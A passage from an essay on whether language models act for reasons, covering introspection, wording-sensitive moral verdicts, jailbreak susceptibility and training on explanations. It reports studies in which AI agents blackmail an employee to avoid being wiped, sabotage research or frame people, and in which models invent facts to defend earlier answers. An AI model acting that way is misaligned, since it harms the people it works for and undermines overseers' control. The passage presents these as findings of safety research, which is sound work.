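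The native preferences are harder to interpret because nobody assigned their weights at random. A model could report them partly from general knowledge of what people want in a cereal, which probably also shapes its choices. Training might have taught it to express that knowledge better on a scale from −100 to 100. The improvement from 0.46 to 0.71 shows that the reports became more accurate, but it's weaker evidence of special access than the result with random weights.

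The study also estimated the "actual" weights from the model's choices, without looking inside the network. A model could make choices that fit a weighted sum without calculating one, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku added correctly without carrying the one. A reader can use an accurate report of the weights to predict how the model's choices would change if a flat had a lower ceiling. That is valuable on the sensitivity test, but it doesn't show how the model gets from the description of the flat to the choice.

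### How well people do

Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation anyone has found between the weights people report and the weights they use, which is only slightly above the trained models' correlation. People can also be badly wrong about what influenced their choices. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

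Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely give an explanation that doesn't match the actual cause of their behavior. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained their choice by citing features of the wrong face.

The stocking study has the same design as a hint experiment, with position as the planted cause. If one unreported influence were enough to show that a producer never acts for reasons, it would show that the shoppers never do either. But people can often do better when the stakes are higher or someone challenges them, and philosophers who still think the shoppers act for reasons usually have that wider record in mind.

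## Moral verdicts that change with the wording

A language model's moral advice can depend on trivial differences in how the question is worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. When asked whether the person should leave the call to help, a model may answer "no". When asked whether the person should stay on the call, it may also answer "no", which is the opposite advice. Readers can judge both answers by a moral standard, whether or not the model has one.

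### Swapping "yes" and "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the moral advice of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people's judgements. Its first study used 22 realistic problems and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In 13 of the problems, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, following a moral rule conflicted with achieving the best overall result. In the other nine, such as whether to save water during a drought, self-interest conflicted with the good of the group.

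In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. They favoured it whether or not the action broke a moral rule, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. This is hard to explain by the view, which many people hold, that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The models' answers to problems about the good of the group are also hard to explain this way. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant taking action. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant taking action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, 404 Media reports.

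The second study, with 474 new participants, swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Suppose a model recommends leaving the call 50% of the time when "yes" means leaving, and 80% of the time when "no" means leaving. The swap moves its answers by 30 points, so at least 30 answers in 100 depend on the wording. The third study used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The swap moved people's answers by 4.6 points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

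The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that chatbot training probably caused the biases. Centaur's results support this by showing that further training need not produce such biases. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and it doesn't separate the effects of training on example answers from those of training on preferences. Preference training could easily fail to correct the yes–no bias, since raters compare answers to one question and don't see how the model would answer the reversed one.

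### Newer models

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas from the same materials to ten newer models, with varying amounts of reasoning. When "yes" and "no" change places, the answer could follow the word itself, its position among the options, or the verdict it expresses. Huang separated these by changing the order of the options and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. (Labels can have effects of their own. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".)

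Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the largest shift. Without a chain of thought, it was 91 points less likely to choose a course of action when "yes" stood for it than when "no" did. A bias against the word "yes" accounted for 70 of those points, and a bias towards the last option accounted for the other 21. When "no" was printed first, the two biases opposed each other, and the shift was 49 points.

A chain of thought reduced the 91-point shift by 70 points. In Claude Opus 5, a newer model, it reduced the shift by 28 points, and every bias was small at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost free of bias on yes-or-no questions, even without a chain of thought. But with neutral labels, it tended to answer affirmatively both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. This tendency measured 0.42 out of a maximum of 1, and 0.22 with more reasoning. When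 Huang rewrote the whole question instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", the tendency shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, so it may depend on those particular verbs. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias.

Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each course was. The difference between the two ratings, θ, runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when a model rates the courses equally. The probability of choosing a course then roughly follows this formula:

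P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here m measures the pull of the word "yes" and s measures how gradually the choice changes as the ratings change. The sign before m is plus when "yes" stands for the course and minus when "no" does. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a chain of thought, m was −0.111 and s was 0.199. If it rated the courses equally, it would choose a given course 36% of the time when "yes" stood for it and 64% of the time when "no" did. If θ were 0.8, the figures would be 97% and 99%.

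The wording therefore matters most when a model rates the two courses of action about equally. Something trivial may settle a close call for a person too, so a model whose verdict shifts with the wording could still be responding to reasons in clearer cases. But people are most likely to want advice on close calls.

Forcing a model to answer "yes" or "no" can also hide a fairly stable verdict. When the models stated a decision in their own words, they committed to one course of action in 97.5% of responses. These decisions closely followed the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

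### Changing the facts

An adviser that gave the same verdict on everything would be unaffected by wording, so the sensitivity test also requires verdicts to change when the moral reasons change. Huang did not alter the facts of any story, but Himmelreich (2026) varied both the case and the wording in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*. He was checking a finding by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) that a reasoning model was far more likely than GPT-4o to recommend sacrificing one person to save several.

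In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. Many people accept pulling the lever but not pushing the man. The table shows how often two models answered "yes".

| Wording | GPT-4o, lever | GPT-4o, push | o3-mini, lever | o3-mini, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
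| "Should I…?", with the case only named | 14% | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| The same, with "No or Yes" as the options | 14% | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| "Should I…?", with the case described | 100% | 0% | 100% | 71% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 0% | 100% | 53% |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in about 70% of its responses to those two wordings, so its 14% does not mean that it usually answered "no". Nine days earlier, the first wording had produced "yes" 30% of the time. With the last two wordings, GPT-4o's verdict depended entirely on whether the case involved a lever or a push.

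The model o3-mini distinguished the cases less sharply. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall results, might think it was right to do so, because the same number of people die in both cases. Researchers therefore must take a moral position before they can grade this half of the test. The last row also changes more than the wording, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

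Both cases are also famous, so a model could have learned a separate verdict on each from books about ethics. The smaller GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" in the lever case even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answer may not have been a verdict on the case.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on 2,939 less familiar dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. Repeating a question unchanged produced a different verdict 4% to 13% of the time. Small edits to the text changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, so the edits probably had little effect of their own. Telling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, even though the events stayed the same. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because a reader might trust someone's account of her own quarrel less than a neutral one. The models also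 blamed a narrator more if she admitted to a pattern of such behaviour, which is morally relevant.

Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, used simpler norms. Someone in a kitchen asks for "the mug" when there are clean and dirty ones nearby, and which one they want depends on whether they are serving drinks or washing up. Even the strongest models tested applied such norms inconsistently, sometimes in nearly identical scenes, and had particular trouble when norms were unstated or in conflict. People disagreed too. In the two kinds of conflict tested, only 31% and 37% of their responses picked just the expected object.

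Models' verdicts follow morally relevant facts, but much else can also affect them, including facts that should make no difference. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models dilemmas involving people with different protected characteristics, and all nine showed significant biases.

### What the size of the effect shows

A framing effect alone can't rule out guidance by reasons without ruling it out for people too, since their judgements also shift with the wording. But the size of the effect matters. Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism that recognises reasons in an understandable pattern, and an average shift of 4.6 points is easily compatible with one. With a shift of 33.7 points, two users who ask the same question in opposite ways will get conflicting advice at least a third of the time. With a shift of 91 points, the wording determines nearly every answer, but that figure comes from one model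 without a chain of thought, and the same model did much better with one. The sensitivity test therefore gives a result for a particular model and setting, not for language models as a class.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's biases often serve them well, and suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice. A preference for inaction might sometimes pass that test, because an adviser who knows little about a situation has some reason to be cautious. A preference for the word "no" is harder to defend, because "no" is a cautious answer to "Do you approve?" but a permissive answer to "Do you oppose?"

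### Two answers in one conversation

Suppose a user has promised to help a friend move house but then gets a better invitation, and a model's advice is to keep the promise. Another user describes the same situation but dwells on the invitation, and gets a defense of breaking the promise. The model generates each answer without access to the other conversation, so it can't detect the conflict. The users can't keep score in Brandom's sense either, because each has seen only one answer.

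The commitment test can begin only when someone puts both answers into one conversation. Huang sent every question as a separate request, so the results show how often answers conflict but not how models respond to the conflict. A good response would withdraw one answer or identify a relevant difference between the cases. Such a difference sometimes exists. In an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, which Millière (2025) discusses in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, someone has a duty to keep a promise, but a stronger duty to prevent a serious accident overrides it. A model could therefore consistently defend keeping a promise to a friend in one case and breaking a promise to prevent an accident in another.

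A plausible response would not be enough to pass, however. GPT-4 made false claims to stay consistent with a wrong first answer, and other models invented facts to support answers that researchers had steered them towards. A model could also invent a difference between the two promises. An experimenter could check by describing a third case with the supposed difference and seeing whether the verdict changes accordingly. She could also object to each of the original answers in separate conversations. If the model always gives up the answer she objects to, it is deferring to her and has no settled view about the promise.

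### When norms conflict

Millière argues that language models cannot weigh duties as Ross describes. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict. For example, a student might ask a model to argue for a hateful position to help with a debate. Millière thinks that preference training only strengthens separate tendencies to respond to certain prompts in certain ways. When two tendencies conflict, the prompt's emphasis determines which one shapes the response. He calls this shallow alignment. Con artists exploit similar conflicts in people, but someone with time to think can consider how much each norm matters in the situation.

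Part of Millière's evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1. Prompts that stressed the user's need for help led it to write harmful text even when its chain of thought included a safety concern. The concern seems to have had little effect on the answer, so the model would fail the cause test. In his view, real deliberation requires a model to detect a conflict between norms, judge how much each one matters, resolve the conflict on that basis and act on the result.

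One reply is that weighing could itself be a competition between tendencies, if the strength of each tendency depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. The Othello model combined many local rules into a coherent board, and a language model might combine moral considerations in a similar way. The dispute would then be about what determines the strength of each tendency. Millière's examples show that the emphasis of a prompt can influence the verdict more than the harm at stake, but they don't show that it always does.

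Millière's own discussion of OpenAI's deliberative alignment offers some support for this reply. The method trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. It made o1 less likely to comply with harmful requests and less likely to refuse legitimate ones. A stronger general tendency to refuse would have reduced harmful compliance but increased mistaken refusals, so the training must have made o1 better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Millière considers the method promising but points out that o1 still failed to block 28% of attacks in one test of the most effective techniques.

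He also considers the objection that people fall for such tricks even though they can deliberate. He replies that people fail when something such as time pressure or distraction interferes with their deliberation, and that AI systems don't face the same constraints. But a forceful prompt might interfere with a model's weighing of reasons much as pressure interferes with a person's. If so, successful attacks alone can't show that a model lacks this capacity. They do show that the capacity was unreliable in o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are both much older than the newest models Huang tested.

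## Training a model on explanations as well as examples

In Millière's view, preference training only strengthens separate tendencies. If that is right, and a model learns only which responses go with which prompts, then adding the reasons for a response to its training text should barely change its behaviour. Several teams tested this prediction in 2026.

Models can learn a behaviour without the reason for it. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was sensible on its own, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?"

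### Refusing to blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's models behave when they could gain from doing something unethical. In one fictional scenario, an AI agent with the goal of serving American interests reads a company's email. It learns that an employee is about to wipe it, with his bosses' approval, and that he is having an affair, which the agent could use to blackmail him. Other scenarios tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three kinds of scenario.

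The researchers generated scenarios that closely resembled the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. Even so, the rate fell only to 15%.

For another training set, the researchers added instructions to the prompt while generating the responses, then deleted them before training. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The AI again resisted temptation in every transcript, but it wrote more about its ethical obligations. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%. The deliberation was in the visible reply because they had switched off the separate chain of thought.

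The results were similar when every training set had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. But the sets differed in more than their reasons. In one of the transcripts where the AI deliberates, it also plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels, which teaches the model what to do instead. And in one of the plainer transcripts, the AI still gives a reason, rejecting sabotage because it would compromise its integrity.

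### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In a third training set, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security specialist at an electricity grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. The AI declines to give a figure, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the AI deliberating in scenarios like the test.

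| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical deliberation | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical deliberation | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

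The last row concerns how the researchers produced the advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewrite, the advice hardly helped. The rewrite could have changed the recommendations as well as the reasons for them, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either.

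The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misbehaviour on held-out measures of this kind. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These results count against simple copying, since the advice contained no emails to act on and no AI facing replacement. But in both the advice and the test, someone could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or getting around oversight. A model could transfer this more abstract pattern from the advice to the test without treating any particular consideration as a reason.

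The model's stated reasoning also changed. Before the training, models that chose blackmail often acknowledged an ethical problem and then put their goal first. In a sample from the model trained on advice, the AI compares five options, rejects blackmail as coercive and accepts the wipe as a legitimate decision by the company. A good agent would give reasons like these, but hint experiments have shown that the reasons a model states may not be the ones that led to its choice.

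### Explanations before examples

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on both reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither was about blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training in open models. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model learns to predict documents that discuss its specification, which is its developer's account of how it should behave and why.

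In the simplest experiment, researchers trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, while the other's attributed them to pro-American values. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on examples of the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Both effects were weaker when the researchers left out the cheese examples.

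Li and colleagues then wrote a specification about self-preservation. It draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify any means. They tested two Qwen models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. The examples in the table are single-turn conversations with a chain of thought.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
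|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

With enough examples, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehaviour without the documents, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs.

Another comparison used three specifications with the same five rules. The first gave the rules alone, and the second added explanations of the values behind them. The third added detailed subrules without reasons and was about as long as the second. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. Li and colleagues also counted how often a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful act. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

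### What the explanation might be doing

Suppose a model is trained on an explanation that blackmail is wrong because it coerces people, and it later refuses to blackmail Kyle. The explanation may have given the model a reason it acts on, so that it now refuses because blackmail would coerce Kyle. The explanation may only have narrowed down which pattern the training examples illustrate. Or it may have made the model more likely to produce a character, such as an honest and considerate assistant, who would refuse whether or not the model recognizes the coercion.

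The cheese experiment looks like a case of narrowing. The examples fit a taste for cheap things and a taste for American things equally well, so the choice between them must depend on something else. Suppose the documents make affordability nine times as likely as patriotism to be the explanation for the examples. If both explanations predict every example equally well, the ratio stays at nine to one after training on the examples, and the model extends the pattern to cheap art.

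Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, point out a complication. Documents in praise of affordability might make a model favour cheap things even without the cheese examples. To isolate what the combination adds, they compare four versions of a model:

(documents and examples) − (examples only) − (documents only) + (neither)

Suppose a model prefers the cheaper item 80% of the time after training on both the examples and the documents, 55% after the examples alone, 60% after the documents alone and 50% after neither. Training on both then adds 15 points more than the sum of the separate gains (80 − 55 − 60 + 50). Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models with both values, and this extra gain was clearly positive in six of the twelve tests and marginally positive in one. Llama showed an extra gain of 16 points for pro-American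 values but none for affordability. The explanation sometimes changes what a model learns from the examples, but much less reliably than the original experiment suggests.

### When a few examples disagree

Baines and colleagues also invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, which ranks crews by factors such as skill and waiting time, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained different versions of a model on documents about one kind of clerk or the other, then on 8,192 examples in which both policies picked the same crew. On new cases where the policies picked different crews, the version trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

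The researchers then replaced 164 examples, or 2%, with cases that went against what the model had read. The charter version now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The profit version chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

We would expect this fragility if the documents only narrow the pattern. Suppose they make the charter 1,000 times as likely as profit to explain the clerk's behaviour. Examples on which both policies agree don't change that ratio. If each conflicting example is ten times as probable under profit, three of them cancel the charter's advantage and a fourth makes profit ten times as likely as the charter. The model saw 164 such examples and none that favoured the charter. A new employee might draw the same conclusion if colleagues ignored the official rules whenever following them cost money.

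The charter may still have been an operative reason before the reversal, since training changes the parameters directly and could have removed it. It is more revealing that, in conversation, the reversed model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, even though it now usually chose the cheapest crew. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model quoted the charter in its chain of thought and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

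A further test checked more directly whether the charter guided the choices. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, while the documents covered all seven. A model that follows a clause because it is in the charter should also follow the two that were not demonstrated. Training on the documents raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without working through any cases.

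However, the experiment tests motives better than reasons, because the brief for the documents' writers made applying the charter the clerk's defining objective but gave no argument that the charter was fair. Li and colleagues' specification did argue for its rules. When Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, training with 2% contrary examples raised misbehaviour from 6% to 31%, while misbehaviour reached 65% in a model that had not been trained on the documents. Training on the explanations gave some protection, but with 20% contrary examples the model misbehaved as often as it had before any of this training.

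### A change of character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give the response it contains.

This would explain some otherwise strange results. Models trained to write insecure code that nobody asked for may express a wish to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. The same code doesn't have this effect if the training prompts explicitly ask for it. Without the request, inserting a security flaw suggests malice rather than mere obedience. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

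Another team found a feature inside GPT-4o that controls this broad misbehaviour. The model behaves worse when the feature is strengthened and better when it is suppressed. Even before any such training, the feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. A representation of character can therefore pass the cause test. Marks and colleagues regard such shifts as conditioning a predictor on new evidence, an idea that some critics apply to all training.

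Some of Kutasov and colleagues' results also fit this view. Claude Sonnet 4 was much less likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. The harm is the same whatever the AI is called, so this difference is a failure of sensitivity. The difference makes sense if post-training has attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and other names lead the model to draw on less scrupulous AIs from fiction. Kutasov and colleagues also trained on well-behaved responses that followed an instruction to be ruthless. This reduced misbehaviour further, perhaps because behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character.

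If explanations work by changing the character, training on stories about bad AIs should do harm. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of this on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One version was trained on roughly 340 million tokens of text about AIs that behave well, another on as much text about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason through mathematics, coding and similar tasks, without any safety training.

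On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the versions ranked as expected. But on most of the wider conversation tests, the two versions trained on stories scored about the same, and at least as well as the version trained on none. The version trained on stories about bad AIs did best on one benchmark of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that the stories may mainly have made the topic of AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model. This would be a further explanation, and if it is right, neither the reasons nor the character in a text matters much.

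Anthropic found more lasting effects than OpenAI did. In its experiments, the benefit of training on documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. The two results may not conflict, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only reasoning and coding.

A model can also learn about a character without adopting it. After training on the constitution, Anthropic's models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits in their training documents but didn't reliably show them in conversation. A commenter on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining* worried that a model which already has a sense of itself might interpret such documents as describing what people want it to display. One of the researchers replied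 that their method normally trains a base model, which hasn't yet learned that it is an assistant.

### Training that changes the stated reasons

Training can also replace good stated reasons with bad ones. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on moral rules of thumb about fairness and cheating. They trained some versions on the original rules, which came from a dataset based partly on Reddit posts, and others on self-interested opposites written by GPT-5 mini. The models then responded to dilemmas about revealing or concealing something, and two researchers classified the models' reasons without knowing which version had written them.

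Before fine-tuning, 40% of LLaMA-3.2-11B's rationales cited rules or professional boundaries and 40% cited moral principles. After it learned the self-interested rules, 85% cited self-interest. In one case, executives had intervened to favour someone. The original model chose to reveal this for the sake of fairness. The retrained model chose to say that the investigation had found no issues, to avoid damaging the company's reputation.

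A prompt to value honesty and fairness could undo the change. With it, all the retrained model's sampled rationales cited moral principles. A prompt with the opposite message made 85% of the original model's rationales self-interested without any fine-tuning. These percentages are based on about 20 responses per condition. The other two models shifted in the same direction, but Pixtral-12B often wrote incoherent answers, and about 70% of Qwen-3.5-9B's rationales still cited moral principles.

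In the published examples, the action and the rationale changed together. The new rationale may have led to the new action, or training may have changed each separately. The self-interested training texts were also much longer than the others and had a larger vocabulary, so some of the shift may come from their style. The phrase "protect reputation" appeared in nearly 10% of the retrained LLaMA's outputs, which is consistent with either explanation.

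### How to tell the explanations apart

Narrowing happens during training, while an operative reason influences the model when it answers, so both accounts could be true of the same model. It might learn the pattern "refuse when someone is being coerced" from documents, and the coercion in each new case might then cause it to refuse. A change of character could also involve reasons, since being considerate partly means giving weight to what would hurt people.

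An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the examples fixed and varying the explanation. Several copies of a model would be trained on the same examples of refusing to blackmail someone. Before that, one copy would be trained on an explanation that blackmail is wrong because it coerces the victim, and another on an explanation that it is unwise because blackmailers get caught. A third would be trained on a description of a kind and honest AI, without any reference to coercion or getting caught.

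The test would then include threats that nobody could trace. In these cases, the copy trained on explanations about getting caught should blackmail more often, while the copies trained on explanations about coercion and about a kind AI should still refuse. The kind-AI copy should also improve just as much on matters that involve no coercion, such as small lies. If all three copies behaved alike, the content of the explanations would have made no difference.

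Behaviour alone would still not show whether the model recognises coercion or relies on a cue that usually accompanies it, such as the mention of an affair. Researchers could look for features that represent coercion and suppress them, as they did with the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, while holding features for the Assistant's character steady. If the model then stopped refusing in cases that involved coercion but still refused in other cases, that would be strong evidence that coercion had become a reason the model acts on. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a complete mechanistic explanation of several of their findings.

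## Does the design of these systems rule out guidance by reasons?

Such an experiment would be unnecessary if the design of language models already ruled out guidance by reasons. Three papers from 2026 argue that it does, or very probably does, and each starts from a different fact: a model turns its input into probabilities by a fixed calculation, its later training maximises a single score, and its parameters stay the same during a conversation. These facts are mostly beyond dispute, but what follows from them is much less clear.

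### A mapping from inputs to outputs

Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, and his argument has five steps:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
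4. Language models have neither of these capacities, so they lack free will in that sense.
5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the way thoughts are about things. Someone who sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought that is about a dog and means something to her, which Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so its meaning is derived. A man who deceives a friend regards the action as his own, unlike a man who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver can defend or regret what he did as his own act, while the seizure expresses no commitment.

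Keshet's argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which he supports by describing how the models work. They compute probabilities from patterns in text, without contact with the things the text is about. He cites John Searle, who argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that a dictionary only leads from words to other words. Keshet doubts that adding images helps much, because models that accept them often make little use of them and rely on text. He also denies that a chain of thought is deliberation. A system may write several lines of reasoning and keep the most frequent answer, but it selects by likelihood or a score and endorses none of them. He concludes that reasons do not guide what a model writes, and that the model does not own that text.

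Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing. If a model gives "leave the call" a probability of 0.6 and "stay on the call" 0.4, a random number determines which one it writes, and that number has nothing to do with the roommate's problem. But he also lists greedy decoding among the ways of picking a token, and greedy decoding removes the random draw while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If randomness were the obstacle, removing it would be enough to produce guidance by reasons. Keshet doesn't believe that, since on his own account free will depends on authorship and not on whether an act is random. The question is therefore whether the calculation that produces the probabilities, which finishes before the draw, responds to reasons.

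A mapping from inputs to outputs describes the calculation completely, but this does not by itself exclude reasons. Suppose a scientist could write down how Ana's brain would respond to every possible situation, with probabilities where needed. That complete mapping would not show that Ana put on her boots for no reason, because it would describe her memory of the rain in other terms. A lawful description at one level is compatible with a description in terms of reasons at another. Keshet can hardly object, because he allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis.

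The opposite case is just as instructive. Millière and Buckner recall a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up each remark in a giant database of all possible exchanges. It could have the same mapping as an intelligent speaker, yet looking up a reply is not weighing anything. The same mapping can come from a process that reasons guide or from one that they do not. Learning that a model implements a mapping therefore tells us nothing about which kind of process it is. (Language models are not literally such databases, since they write sentences that their training text did not contain and have limited room for memorised text.)

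One of the objections Keshet answers draws on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Keshet replies that this is a method of prediction and does not show that the system has meaningful states of its own. That is a fair answer to anyone who infers that a system has beliefs only because it is convenient to treat it as if it did.

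Keshet's answer to functionalism is weaker. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in a brain or in anything else. Keshet replies that equivalent input-output behaviour does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists care about the roles of internal states as well as outward behaviour, so Block's machine would fail their standard. The Othello-GPT result matters a great deal to them because changing the model's internal board changed its moves to match.

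Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, as long as those causes respond to reasons in the right way. Keshet accepts this but says that statistical correlations, rather than control that responds to reasons, govern a model's behaviour. He treats these as alternatives, but they need not be. Whether a process responds to reasons depends on what it would do if the reasons changed, and a process learned from correlations may do well or badly on that test. GPT-4 did badly on it when decoding ciphers, while Othello-GPT did well when predicting legal moves. The two models have broadly the same design, so their design can't explain the difference.

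### Borrowed meaning

The remaining claim is that a model's words have only derived meaning. One reply draws on Saul Kripke's and Hilary Putnam's work on reference. A person can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing true about him, because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who knew him. Mandelkern and Linzen, according to Millière and Buckner, think a model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as a member of the community of speakers. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make a similar point about a model's internal states. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's internal states, so a causal chain connects cats to those states.

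These replies show that a model's output can have meaning. They are weaker against Keshet's argument, because meaning that a model inherits from human speakers is roughly what he calls derived meaning. They also don't easily explain how new names get their meaning. A model can draw a picture with typed characters and give part of it a name that no earlier speaker has used for that thing.

Another reply goes further by appealing to the function of a model's internal states. Mollo and Millière, whose view Millière and Buckner describe, argue that training on human preferences selects internal states partly for their contribution to factually accurate answers. Those states then have the function of tracking the world and, like the frog's state, would be about it even if nobody had ever interpreted them. Pretraining alone may not be enough on this view, since it selects states only for their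 contribution to predicting text.

There is also some evidence that a model can learn from text about things it has never perceived. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick with GPT-3, which had learned only from text. The prompts paired the names of reddish colours with the three numbers that specify them on a screen. The model could then match bluish colours to their numbers, so it had learned something about how the colours relate to one another. The experimenters also rotated the whole colour space so that memorised pairs would not help. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that structure alone does not determine what a state is about, because other things could stand in the same relations.

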